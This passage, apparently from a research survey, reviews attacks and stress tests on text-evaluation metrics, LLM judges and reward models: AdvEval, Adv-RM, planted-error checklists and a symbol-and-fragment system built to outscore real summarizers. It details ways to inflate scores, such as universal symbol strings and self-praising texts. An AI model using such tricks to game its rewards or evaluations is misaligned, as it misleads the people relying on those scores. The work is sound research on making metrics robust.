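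The formula also hides errors that the judge and the metric share. If both give 80 to a reply that people would give 20, the feedback is zero and the search moves on. Earlier searches for images on which classifiers disagree had the same limit. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) notes that no such image exists if both models draw the boundary between two classes in the same place. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) uses disagreements to compare models and warns that they don't measure absolute performance. AdvEval's success rate likewise measures disagreement with PaLM 2 or GPT-4, and using the same model to write and grade the texts makes them more likely to fit that model's preferences.

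To check the judge, Chen and colleagues had doctoral students label 780 attack texts as good or bad, with three students per text and the majority deciding. They counted the judge's rating as "good" if it was above 50. The judge agreed with the students as follows:

| Texts written by | Dialogue | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 78% | 99% |
| BERT-Attack | 78% | 83% | 90% |
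| AdvEval | 75% | 78% | 72% |

Chen and colleagues report average agreement above 80 percent between the judge and the students, but that average includes texts from the other two attacks. On AdvEval's own 260 texts, the judge matched the students on about 194, or 75 percent. The metric was probably right on most of the rest, since its verdict was the opposite of the judge's.

This check shows that most of the errors AdvEval found are real. If the 75 percent agreement for dialogue held across all successful attacks on DailyDialog, the corrected success rate would be about 70 percent, still well above TextFooler's uncorrected rates. This correction is rough because the published agreement figures combine good and bad texts, and the judge may be much less reliable on one kind than the other.

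The judge's lower accuracy on AdvEval's dialogue replies and questions is expected, since the search rewards its mistakes, but the texts may also be harder to judge. The students agreed with one another only 77 percent of the time on dialogue and summaries and 68 percent on questions, so Chen and colleagues argue that the judge is about as reliable as a person. This comparison somewhat overstates the judge's reliability. A majority of three filters out some individual mistakes, so another student would be expected to match the majority more often than any two students match each other.

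### Removing the judge, and training on the attacks

Chen and colleagues also ran the search using only the metric's score as feedback. On DailyDialog, the success rates against UniEval fell from 95 to 34 percent for underrating and from 96 to 6 percent for overrating. The larger drop for overrating makes sense because the easiest way to raise a decent metric's score is to write a good reply, which does not count as overrated. But this version was also bound to be at a disadvantage because the judge, which it never consulted, still decided what counted as a success. Leaving the evaluation criteria out of the prompt had a smaller effect, reducing underrating by UniEval from 68 to 61 percent on news summaries.

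To make a metric more robust, the researchers fine-tuned PoE-Large, a dialogue metric, on its usual data plus about 3,600 attack texts from either AdvEval or TextFooler. Training on TextFooler's texts cut TextFooler's success rate on DailyDialog from 52 to 9 percent for underrating and from 27 to 6 percent for overrating. Training on AdvEval's texts hardly reduced AdvEval's success rate, which fell from 95 to 93 percent for underrating and stayed at 98 percent for overrating.

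Chen and colleagues suggest that AdvEval's texts are too varied and complex for the metric to adapt to. Wrong labels are another possible reason. If the judge mislabelled a quarter of the dialogue texts, the metric would have learned many of the judge's mistakes during training.

### Attacks on metrics as strong as the judge

AdvEval needs a judge that is better than the metric it attacks, so it has no suitable judge when the target is the strongest model available. When Chen and colleagues attacked InstructGPT, a prompted OpenAI model, they no longer trusted a single model to be clearly better, so they used PaLM 2 and GPT-4 together as the judge. On 50 dialogues, attempts to make InstructGPT underrate a text succeeded in 24 percent of cases, and attempts to make it overrate one succeeded in 84 percent.

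A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors in grading too, including between two different kinds of judge. Replacing PaLM 2 with a current model would probably give more accurate labels, but the new judge might also share more errors with a modern metric.

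The overlap may grow if developers train metrics on labels written by language models, as *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) does with COMET-type metrics. A judge that resembles the model that wrote the labels would tend to make the same mistakes as the metric.

### Later work with separate graders

The closest successor to AdvEval keeps the model that guides the search separate from the graders. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked the reward models used to train language models. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to write answers y to a prompt x that maximize

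R₁(x, y) − λ × R₂(x, y), with R₁(x, y) above a threshold.

R₁ is the reward model under attack, and R₂ is a second reward model that has the same role as AdvEval's judge. The threshold is R₁'s average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

The weight λ was between 8 and 12, whereas AdvEval's α was 1. With equal weights, the generator can succeed by finding answers that both models rate highly, but by different amounts. In a test where a third reward model defined true quality, equal weights cut the success rate from 93 to 16 percent. AdvEval screens out such answers when it counts successes, but its feedback formula still rewards them.

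For the main test, Bukharin and colleagues paired each Adv-RM answer with an ordinary answer that the target model scored lower. The attack succeeded if a grader preferred the ordinary answer. The graders were four people, who did not know which attack had produced which answer, and two language models:

| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
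| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks showed that the Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, and that Llama-Nemotron rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle. Human and model graders mostly agreed about these failures, but the success rate against Llama-Nemotron depends heavily on the grader, and the attack would have looked like a near failure if Llama 405B had been the only one. Bukharin and colleagues warn that the attack texts may fool language-model graders too. Their procedure also made it harder for a model grader to count an attack as successful, because the grader had to prefer the same answer in both orders of presentation.

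Training on the attacks worked for Bukharin and colleagues, unlike in AdvEval. They added about 1,000 attack answers to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two such rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The difference could be due to more accurate labels, retraining from scratch, or both. Like AdvEval, the method misses answers that both reward models wrongly rate highly.

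A model can also write the test texts without deciding how good they are. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers, one of them objectively correct, to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A larger model rewrote the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novelty, while trying to keep it wrong. The rewriting raised the average error rate across seven judges by 6.9 percentage points. Because correctness does not depend on a judge's opinion, this design can expose errors that all language models share. It is much harder to apply to the quality of a summary or a conversation.

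Where no objective answer exists, people can check the texts before researchers use them. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had one model write altered test items and another check them. A person could then accept, edit or reject each item. The reviewer accepted the items for three of the four benchmarks without changes. The fourth benchmark used records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and the reviewer had to edit 14 of the 16 records that the model had tried to make worse. Dev and colleagues attribute the need for these edits mainly to the writing model's safety guardrails.

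## Tests that insert known errors into good text

Researchers can test a metric without a judge by inserting errors into good text. If they change "1979" to "1997" in a correct translation, they know the result is worse, so a sound metric should give it a lower score. This method usually doesn't show how much worse the changed text is.

An early example is a test of ADEM, a neural network that predicts how people would rate replies in Twitter conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) ran it on conversations with average human ratings of 4 or higher. ADEM gave the replies an average of only 2.75. The average was still 2.75 when the researchers reversed the word order, and 2.73 when they kept only the nouns. The stock reply "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the original reply in 87 percent of cases.

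*Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), which introduced ADEM, had already noted that the metric avoids extreme scores. The paper attributes this to training on squared error, which heavily penalizes wrong extreme predictions and so favours scores near the average. Sai and colleagues instead point to ADEM's formula, which multiplies the reply's vector by those of the conversation and the reference. They argue that this pushes the vectors of different replies close together, which makes their scores similar.

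### Checklists with an expected drop

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, extended this approach to 25 metrics and six tasks, including translation, summarization and dialogue. They wrote 34 templates, most of which damage a text in one respect. One makes a question harder to answer by removing its question word, such as "When" in "When was he born?" Another makes a summary less coherent by reordering its sentences. A few templates, such as shortening "we are" to "we're", should leave the score unchanged. The same is true of the empty sentences that later researchers added to summaries.

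To find out how far each score ought to fall, they showed the templates to 15 computer science graduates, who rated from 0 to 10 how much each kind of change alters a text. They then compared the expected drop with the metric's. If t is the original text, t′ the damaged one, and both H (the human score) and M (the metric's score) run from 0 to 1, the deviation is

(H(t′) − H(t)) − (M(t′) − M(t)).

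Suppose people would lower the score by 0.8 for a negation that reverses the meaning, but the metric lowers it by only 0.05. The deviation is then −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. A negative deviation means the metric penalizes the error too little, and a positive one means it penalizes the error too much.

No metric handled every template well. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings of ordinary output, but their scores barely changed when a template negated a translation, replaced a word with its antonym, or changed a name or number. When words were jumbled, BLEURT and MoverScore scores changed about as much as human ratings did, but BERTScore's did not. None of the dialogue metrics penalized evasive replies such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?".

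These deviations are approximate because the graduates rated kinds of change rather than individual texts, and dropping a word can ruin one sentence but hardly affect another. The formula also depends on how a metric spreads its scores, so a metric that uses only a narrow part of its scale will look insensitive even if it always ranks the damaged text lower. Later tests avoid both problems by checking only the order of two scores.

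### A paraphrase against a near-copy

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, made the order hard to get right. Each of their tests starts from a reference, such as "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year." One candidate is a faithful paraphrase, which gives the amount as "one hundred billion dollars". The other copies the reference word for word, except that the amount is now "$814 billion". The metric passes if

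M(reference, paraphrase) > M(reference, near-copy with the error).

The paraphrase should keep the meaning of the reference but look as different from it as possible, while the near-copy should change the meaning and otherwise look as similar as possible. For reference-free metrics, the human translation replaces the paraphrase, and the near-copy is a Google Translate output with an error added. Chen and Eger expected Google Translate to follow the source more literally than the human translation.

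The test needs no new annotators because the researchers know which candidate is correct. Programs inserted 12 kinds of error. Nine affect the content, such as a wrong name, number or pronoun, and three affect fluency, such as a spelling mistake. Some paraphrases came from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that people had already labelled as having the same meaning. Chen and Eger made others by translating the reference into German and back. Automatic methods like these also introduce unintended mistakes, including phrases such as "dollars billion" in about 1 percent of the number tests.

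Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on this test. The table gives the average accuracy of metrics that compare a translation with a reference, and their correlation with human ratings of single translations from the WMT contests. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other.

| Metric | All 12 errors | Nine content errors | Correlation with human ratings |
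|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (single sentences) | 33% | 27% | 0.38 |
| ROUGE | 34% | 29% | 0.43 |
| MoverScore | 48% | 47% | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 65% | 61% | 0.62 |
| COMET | 67% | 67% | 0.68 |
| BLEURT | 75% | 80% | 0.71 |
| BARTScore (balanced version) | 78% | 78% | 0.59 |
| Inference model NLI-R | 85% | 92% | 0.45 |
| Inference model NLI-D | 87% | 92% | 0.44 |

BLEU and ROUGE did much worse than chance because they count shared words, and the near-copy shares almost all of its words with the reference. They preferred the wrong candidate about two times in three. On summaries, their accuracy was about 18 percent, and MoverScore's was 29 percent. BERTScore averaged 65 percent for translations and 60 percent for summaries, although Chen and Eger also describe it as performing at or below chance. In one striking failure, BERTScore scored a sentence about President George W. Bush at 0.982 after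 the test changed "he" to "she", and scored a correct paraphrase at 0.980.

The last two rows of the table show Chen and Eger's proposed remedy. A natural language inference model takes two sentences and outputs the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two sentences mean the same if each follows from the other, so Chen and Eger scored translations by averaging the "follows" probability in both directions. In the Bush example, the inference model NLI-R gave the paraphrase 0.951 and the near-copy 0.000.

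Inference models did poorly at ranking ordinary translations, however, with correlations of about 0.45 compared with BERTScore's 0.62. Chen and Eger therefore combined the two kinds of score, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1:

combined score = w × (inference score) + (1 − w) × (existing metric's score).

With the weight w set to 0.2, MoverScore's accuracy on the planted errors rose from 48 to 66 percent, and its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.57 to 0.61. One version of BARTScore improved from 67 to 82 percent in accuracy and from 0.59 to 0.64 in correlation. Metrics trained on human ratings gained less. COMET's correlation improved by 1.5 percent and BLEURT's fell slightly, though both became better at detecting planted errors. For summaries, the best weight was 0.8, which improved both accuracy and correlation by 25 to 30 percent of their original values.

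Inference models mostly performed at chance on the three fluency errors, but this may be less serious than it seems. If one candidate has a single typing error and the other is a stiff paraphrase produced by translating the text into German and back, some readers would prefer the one with the typing error. It is much more certain which candidate should rank higher when the error changes a name or a number.

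### How the comparison changes the result

Translation researchers have built large collections of such pairs, known as challenge sets. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) inserts 35 kinds of change into English translations from ten languages, giving about 31,000 examples, each manually checked to differ only in the intended way. The reference-free metric COMET-QE scored the right translation above an unrelated one only about half the time, and scored a sentence without its final full stop above the complete sentence in 88 percent of cases. Other metrics usually ranked the two versions correctly, but the drop in score often didn't match the severity of the error. For the learned metrics, repeating a word four times caused 9 to 72 percent of the drop caused by deleting the whole translation, while a wrong number caused at most 7 percent of it. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou,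 2022) covers 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of difficulty, some of which a metric can handle only by using the source text. In one example, the German source says that a manager fired a female baker, but the English reference says only "the baker", so the metric needs the source to score "the female baker" above "the male baker". WMT has invited researchers to submit challenge sets for metrics since 2021, and the follow-up *ACES* (2023) submitted the same collection again.

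BERTScore was right 98 percent of the time on DEMETR, by Karpinska and colleagues, and 65 percent of the time on Chen and Eger's test, although the planted errors were similar. The results differ because the metric had to score a different kind of text above the damaged one in each test. DEMETR used the undamaged translation, so a metric could pass by detecting any loss at all. Chen and Eger used a paraphrase, so the metric had to penalize one wrong number more than many harmless changes of wording. BLEU's accuracy was 79 percent on DEMETR and 33 percent on Chen and Eger's test.

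Further checks by Chen and Eger support this explanation. Every metric did worse with the PAWS paraphrases than with back-translated ones, which stayed closer to the reference. When Chen and Eger put a wrong number and a negation in the same sentence, average accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, because the damaged text looked less like the reference. A metric's pass rate therefore means little without a description of the test pairs.

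### Stress tests and the causes of failure

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used planted errors to find out why metrics fail. For translation and summarization, they started with several human versions of the same text, used one as the candidate and the rest as references, and recorded the metric's average score over the dataset. They then damaged the candidates. A metric failed if its average did not drop, or did not keep dropping as the damage increased. For example, cutting off 20 percent of each text should lower the score more than cutting off 10 percent. The metrics passed most of these tests. BLEU passed every translation test despite its weaker agreement with human ratings, perhaps partly because averaging hides its mistakes on individual sentences.

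BERTScore's balanced score did not fall steadily when the ends of news summaries were cut off, even though the summaries lost information and stopped in mid-sentence. Its recall fell because the shortened summaries covered less of the references, but its precision rose and cancelled out the loss. He and colleagues suggest that summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the beginning than at the end, so the remaining words matched the references better on average. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed this test. All metrics passed it on single translated sentences, where the candidate and the reference were nearly identical. He and colleagues advise reporting precision and recall separately, or giving recall more weight.

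Another failure involved MAUVE, a metric for open-ended writing that compares a whole set of generated texts with a set of human ones. It represents each text by the vector that a language model, by default GPT-2, computes at the text's last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in encyclopedia passages of about 256 tokens, and compared GPT-2 with another model, RoBERTa:

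| Position of the random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

GPT-2 mostly attends to the tokens just before the current one, so its last vector contains little information about the start of the passage. RoBERTa attends to particular tokens wherever they are. MAUVE with GPT-2 passed the test because its score fell, but a drop of only 1 percent for gibberish in the opening sentence is hard to defend. It is also doubtful that ten bad tokens justify the 96 percent drop with RoBERTa. The test checks only whether the corrupted text scores lower, so it can't show how large the drop should be.

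Perplexity, which some researchers use as a quality score, can rate nonsense as better than real text. Tianxing He and colleagues picked at random from the ten most common four-token sequences in an encyclopedia dataset and strung them together. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better, and GPT-2 gave this nonsense a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 25.6 for real passages. Once a familiar sequence has begun, the model can easily predict its last tokens, whether or not the sequence makes sense after the previous one. A simple count of repeated sequences detects such text.

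### Graded damage written by language models

Recent studies still plant errors by hand, as Quinjica and colleagues did in translations from Classical Chinese, but language models have taken over some of the work. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, had three open models rewrite correct texts at six levels of damage. For question answering, the levels are:

- 0: a paraphrase in different words
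- 1: simpler or more general wording that is still true
- 2: a missing detail, such as a name or date
- 3: a small factual error, such as a nearby town instead of the right one
- 4: a major error, such as the wrong main person
- 5: a fluent answer that is completely false.

A good metric's scores should fall as the level of inserted errors rises. Eigler and colleagues ranked 28 variants of seven metrics by how closely their scores followed these levels, ranked them again by their agreement with human ratings, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. If the correlation is high, developers could use the artificial texts instead of human ratings to choose a metric.

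The correlation depended on the task. It was between 0.77 and 0.96 for answers in Czech and Slovak, but only between 0.28 and 0.49 for translation from English into Czech. Eigler and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the high quality of the competing systems, which leaves little difference between them in human ratings. For summaries, the correlation ranged from close to zero in one setting with Llama 3.3 to 0.83 with Qwen 3. It was also high for translation from Czech into Ukrainian, but this was partly because the standard version of ROUGE discards most Cyrillic letters and so came near the bottom of both rankings.

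BLEU again had trouble with paraphrases. On the Czech answers, the version that counts sequences of up to four words had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings, but between −0.30 and 0.03 with the intended quality of the artificial texts. A negative value means that the more damaged answers tended to score higher. This may be because level 0 texts must use different words throughout, while level 3 texts can change only one name.

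The true order is less certain here than with hand-planted errors, because a text's level is the one requested in the prompt, and the model may have written something else, as happened with Dev and colleagues' agent records. Eigler and colleagues also expect less consistent damage in languages that the model knows poorly. Their correlations with human-based rankings check the procedure as a whole, but not individual texts.

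According to Eigler and colleagues, Deviyani and Diaz (2025) altered texts with rules and language models to study how a metric's accuracy changes across contexts.

### Whether these tests are attacks

A planted-error test looks for a good text t and a damaged version t′ for which

H(c, t′) < H(c, t) but M(c, t′, r) ≥ M(c, t, r).

As before, c is the source or prompt and r is the reference. The researcher only needs to know that the first inequality holds, not the value of H. In this respect, the tests give more reliable evidence of metric errors than AdvEval, whose results depend on ratings by PaLM 2 or GPT-4.

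In these tests, researchers choose the kind of error before they see any scores. The tests are not attacks in the strict sense, because they don't search for the text that fools the metric most. Choosing the error first avoids the selection problem in Huang and Baldwin's study, which kept only edits that had sharply lowered the score. It also makes the failure rate a fair estimate for that kind of error in that kind of text. But it limits the tests to errors that someone thought of, and He et al. warn that a metric can pass all of their tests and still have other blind spots. Finding those takes an automated search, like the later one for bad translations that COMET rates highly.

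Researchers can know how they edited a text and still may not know whether they made it worse. In their work on ADEM, Sai and colleagues treated removing names from a dialogue reply as a mild change that should hardly affect the score, but Karpinska and colleagues counted the same change in a translation as a critical error. Sai and colleagues also expected a reply to keep its main idea if they retained only its nouns, pronouns and verbs, but people rated 150 of these replies only 2.78 out of 5 on average.

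The ADEM study also included a real attack. Sai and colleagues used the network's gradients to find reply vectors that would score between 4.6 and 4.9, then searched 470,000 Twitter replies for ones with similar vectors. The best replies they found this way averaged 3.62, compared with 2.75 for the original replies. Trying every reply in the collection raised the average to 3.93. A reply taken from another conversation might happen to fit, so they had people rate 250 of the top-scoring replies. The average rating was 1.9.

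Researchers can also test a metric on plainly worthless text, without raters or a good original. UniEval scores summaries by giving a language model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent, and bases its score on the probability of "yes". He et al. submitted a text consisting only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. It contained nothing from the article, but UniEval gave it an overall score of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for summaries written by people.

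## Strings that are not summaries but score like the best summarizers

A string of random symbols is plainly a bad summary, so an attacker who submits only such strings needs no human ratings. A 2006 argument about BLEU, based on counting, was a precursor to this approach.

### How many reorderings keep a BLEU score

BLEU doesn't check where in a sentence the matching runs of words occur. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, calculated how many bad translations BLEU fails to penalize as a result. One of their examples is a garbled machine translation about a man taken "to the American plane, which will to Miami, Florida".

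With punctuation marks counted as words, the sentence has 18 words and therefore 17 pairs of neighbouring words. Ten of these pairs occur in at least one of four human references. Cutting the sentence at the other seven leaves eight pieces. Every matching run of two or more words lies inside a single piece, so shuffling the pieces can't lower the score. If k is the number of words and b the number of matching pairs, the number of possible orders is

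(k − b)!

which here is 8!, or 40,320. One of these versions begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm" and has the same BLEU score as the original. Words that match nothing can also change freely. No reference contains "when" or "taken", so "black" and "helicopters" would do just as well.

The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of mismatches. Callison-Burch and colleagues applied the formula to the output of a leading system from a 2005 contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Some sentences had more than 10^73 possible orders, and about 55 pieces are enough to reach that number.

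They argued that people are unlikely to find so many shuffled versions equally good just because they share a score, but they didn't ask anyone to rate them. The argument is convincing for poor translations but weaker for better ones, because a translation that closely matches a reference breaks into few pieces, so there are few ways to shuffle it. Shuffling also usually only preserves a score, so it can make a bad translation tie with a mediocre one but not beat a good one.

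The same contest showed that BLEU could fail on real systems too. The Arabic-to-English entry that human raters ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It was the only entry in which people had chosen among machine-translated phrases and edited the result. BLEU accounted for 87 percent of the variation in adequacy ratings among the other six entries, but only 14 percent when this one was included. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing very different ones.

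### A bad system that outscores good ones

Mu and Lim built a system that is about as different from a summarizer as possible. They were responding to a common defence of ROUGE, which is that it misjudges single summaries but gives sensible averages for whole systems. The defence fails if a system can produce bad, high-scoring text for article after article. With M for the metric and r for the reference, as before, and S(a) for a system's output on article a, the attack succeeds if, on average over a test set,

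M(S_bad(a), r) > M(S_good(a), r).

S_good consists of six well-known summarizers published between 2017 and 2021. S_bad had to be a system whose output was beyond doubt far worse, so it produces broken sentences and strings of symbols. A summarizer trained to raise its own ROUGE score was rejected because people would have had to judge how bad its output was.

The broken sentences are for ROUGE and METEOR. The program never sees the reference for the article it is working on, so it has to guess which words the reference contains. This is easier than it sounds, since about three-quarters of the words in the reference summaries also occur in the articles. The program works as follows:

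1. A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa predicts how often each word of the article will appear in the reference: never, once or twice.
2. The program marks the predicted words in the article and finds the longest unbroken run of marked words.
3. It copies this run to the output and removes those words from its list of predictions.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the list is empty or the longest remaining run has fewer than three words.

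Correct guesses raise ROUGE-1, and copying whole runs of words also preserves word pairs and word order, which count towards ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The classifier learned from about 287,000 news articles in CNN/DailyMail, each paired with short highlights that serve as its reference summary. Training took less than 14 hours on one graphics processor.

For an article about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, the output starts with a nearly complete sentence and ends with "three in the. the Ashes and he s." It scored 56.8 on ROUGE-1 and 47.3 on METEOR. A readable summary by SimCLS, the strongest of the six summarizers on ROUGE, scored 55.5 and 40.0.

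This text is badly written, but a reader would still learn that a former teammate thinks Pietersen is running out of time to return to the England side. The fragments might even do fairly well on content coverage, the quality Lin validated ROUGE against. Their high scores show that ROUGE doesn't measure readability. Human ratings would be needed to tell whether it also misjudged their content.

### A string of symbols for BERTScore

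BERTScore has a much simpler weakness. Mu and Lim found that a single full stop scores about 0.892 on average against ordinary sentences, higher than any of the six summarizers. But a full stop scores zero on ROUGE because it shares no words with the reference. Adding it to the fragments wouldn't help much, because BERTScore would then score the fragments too.

They therefore used a genetic algorithm to search for a longer string of symbols with the same effect. The algorithm started with ten random strings that contained no letters or digits. In each of up to 2,000 generations, it combined the strings with the highest BERTScore and made random changes. The first round compared the strings with one reference summary. The researchers then looked for the summary on which the winning string scored worst and continued the search against that one. After a few such rounds, the string scored well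 against almost any summary.

Each round took less than two hours on an ordinary two-processor machine, and the search used only BERTScore's output. The attack is universal because the same symbols work for every article. A later attack on chat benchmarks similarly gave one fixed answer to every question.

### Joining the two parts

The final output consists of the symbols, which are designed to fool BERTScore, followed by the fragments, which are designed to fool ROUGE and METEOR. The language model that supplies BERTScore's vectors accepts at most 512 tokens, and the symbols take up more than that, so the fragments are cut off and don't affect BERTScore. ROUGE counts only words and numbers, so the symbols don't affect it. In the Pietersen example, the symbols didn't change the METEOR score either.

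Mu and Lim tested this on the 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail. They also ran a second version that copies runs of two words as well as longer ones. The table shows all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| PNBERT (2019) | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 | 87.73 |
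| T5 (2019) | 43.52 | 21.55 | 40.69 | 38.6 | 88.66 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Attack, runs of three or more | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
| Attack, runs of two or more | 48.18 | 19.84 | 45.35 | 40.6 | 87.80 |

The second version had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and came second on METEOR. Mu and Lim ranked the systems overall by averaging each one's rank on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. SimCLS came first with an average rank of 1.7, the attack second with 2.7 and BART third with 3.3.

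Only this version would take second place, because the first one barely beats SimCLS on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and would rank below BART overall. Neither version beats SimCLS on ROUGE-2 or BERTScore. The joined string also scores lower on BERTScore than the full stop alone, so fooling all the metrics at once means giving up some BERTScore. Still, either version would have passed for a competitive summarizer in a table of results.

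### BERTScore's narrow range

The BERTScores of the real summarizers run only from 86.44 to 88.85, so several years of progress amount to less than 2.5 points. The software's release notes, as listed by PyUp, describe the range as "exceedingly small" when RoBERTa models supply the vectors, and acknowledge that good and bad texts get very similar numbers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the vectors may be responsible. The formula for their optional rescaling is

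rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the average for random sentence pairs. The software's package page, *bert-score 0.3.13*, gives one example in both forms, 0.959 raw and 0.759 rescaled, which implies that b is about 0.831 for English. Two unrelated sentences, in other words, typically score 0.83. Applying the same value to the attack results, on the assumption that they come from the same default model, gives these figures:

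| Text | Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.892 | 0.36 |
| SimCLS | 0.889 | 0.34 |
| BART | 0.886 | 0.33 |
| Symbols and fragments | 0.878 | 0.28 |
| Pointer-generator | 0.864 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.831 | 0.00 |

Rescaling lowers the full stop's score but leaves it in first place, because a linear formula can't change the order. The narrow range of scores explains the small gaps between systems, but not why the full stop scores well above unrelated sentences when it has no more in common with the reference than they do.

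A likely reason is that BERTScore combines precision and recall into one score. A lone full stop is a single token, and most references contain one, so its precision could be close to 1. If it were exactly 1, a recall of about 0.81, lower than that of unrelated sentences, would be enough for a combined score of 0.892. Reporting recall separately, as He and colleagues recommend, might therefore expose the trick.

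An empty output, by contrast, can receive a very low score. In *Unlocking Legal Knowledge* (2024), a study of summaries of Swiss court rulings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned nothing in four cases. The software scored these outputs at around −5,000, which made the model's average negative until the researchers replaced those scores with zeros.

Raw scores are also easy to misread. *YESciEval* (2025), a study of answers to scientific questions, interprets BERTScores near 0.9 as a sign of high semantic similarity, but if those scores are raw, an answer consisting of a single full stop would score about the same.

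### Objections and defences

One objection Mu and Lim answer is that everyone already knew these metrics could be gamed. Earlier studies had shown, for instance, that ROUGE scores rise as summaries get longer. Mu and Lim reply that they went further by building one system that fools three metrics at once, with much worse output than in earlier work. It was also new that a day of computing was roughly enough to match years of research on summarizers.

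The second objection is that the attack is crude and easy to filter out. Mu and Lim answer that the success of such a crude attack reflects badly on the metrics. If metrics improve, they expect attackers to move on to fluent but factually wrong sentences, and they accept that people may then have to check the texts. Researchers can therefore skip human rating only while metrics still give high scores to obviously bad output.

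Developers who optimize for a flawed score can produce bad text by accident, as later happened when training on BLEURT led to universal outputs. This danger is more realistic than someone submitting strings of symbols as summaries, which no honest developer would do. Human evaluation would catch the bad text, but only about half of the more than 30 summarizers in Mu and Lim's full comparison had been evaluated by people.

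The simplest defence is to reject outputs that contain a long series of symbols. That would stop the joined string, but not necessarily the fragments. In the Pietersen example, the fragments alone scored 85.95 on BERTScore, against 85.56 for the SimCLS summary.

To catch the fragments, Mu and Lim tried two grammar checks on 100 test articles. One parses the candidate and the reference and measures how many grammatical relations they share, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The other uses a program that corrects grammatical errors.

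| System | Shared relations (higher is better) | Grammar correction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 0.131 | 1.73 |
| Bottom-Up (2018) | 0.145 | 1.88 |
| PNBERT | 0.179 | 2.15 |
| T5 | 0.198 | 1.59 |
| BART | 0.170 | 2.07 |
| SimCLS | 0.202 | 2.17 |
| Attack | 0.168 | 2.64 |

Mu and Lim consider both checks useful, but the first hardly separates the attack from real summarizers, since it scores the attack higher than two of them and almost as high as BART. The second ranks the attack last, but it also ranks Pointer-generator, the oldest summarizer, well ahead of SimCLS, so it could filter out broken text but not measure quality. Mu and Lim warn that such checks may disagree with human ratings.

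### Reliance on ROUGE and BERTScore in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still depend heavily on both metrics. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarization papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79 percent of them and BERTScore in 44 percent. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95 percent of these papers used automatic metrics, and ROUGE and BERTScore dominated in summarization.

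The main change is the rise of language-model judges, which Yang and colleagues found in fewer than 1 percent of papers before 2023 and 46 percent in 2025. Over the whole period, human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent. The judges are mostly used alongside the older metrics. *Summarizing Speech* (2025) reports that in research on summarizing speech, judges had become the second most used method by 2025, while use of BERTScore and the related BARTScore had been declining since 2023. A 2025 contest for systems that write meeting minutes still used ROUGE, BERTScore and BARTScore as its standard metrics, although its report, *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), calls automatic evaluation "a noisy proxy" for quality.

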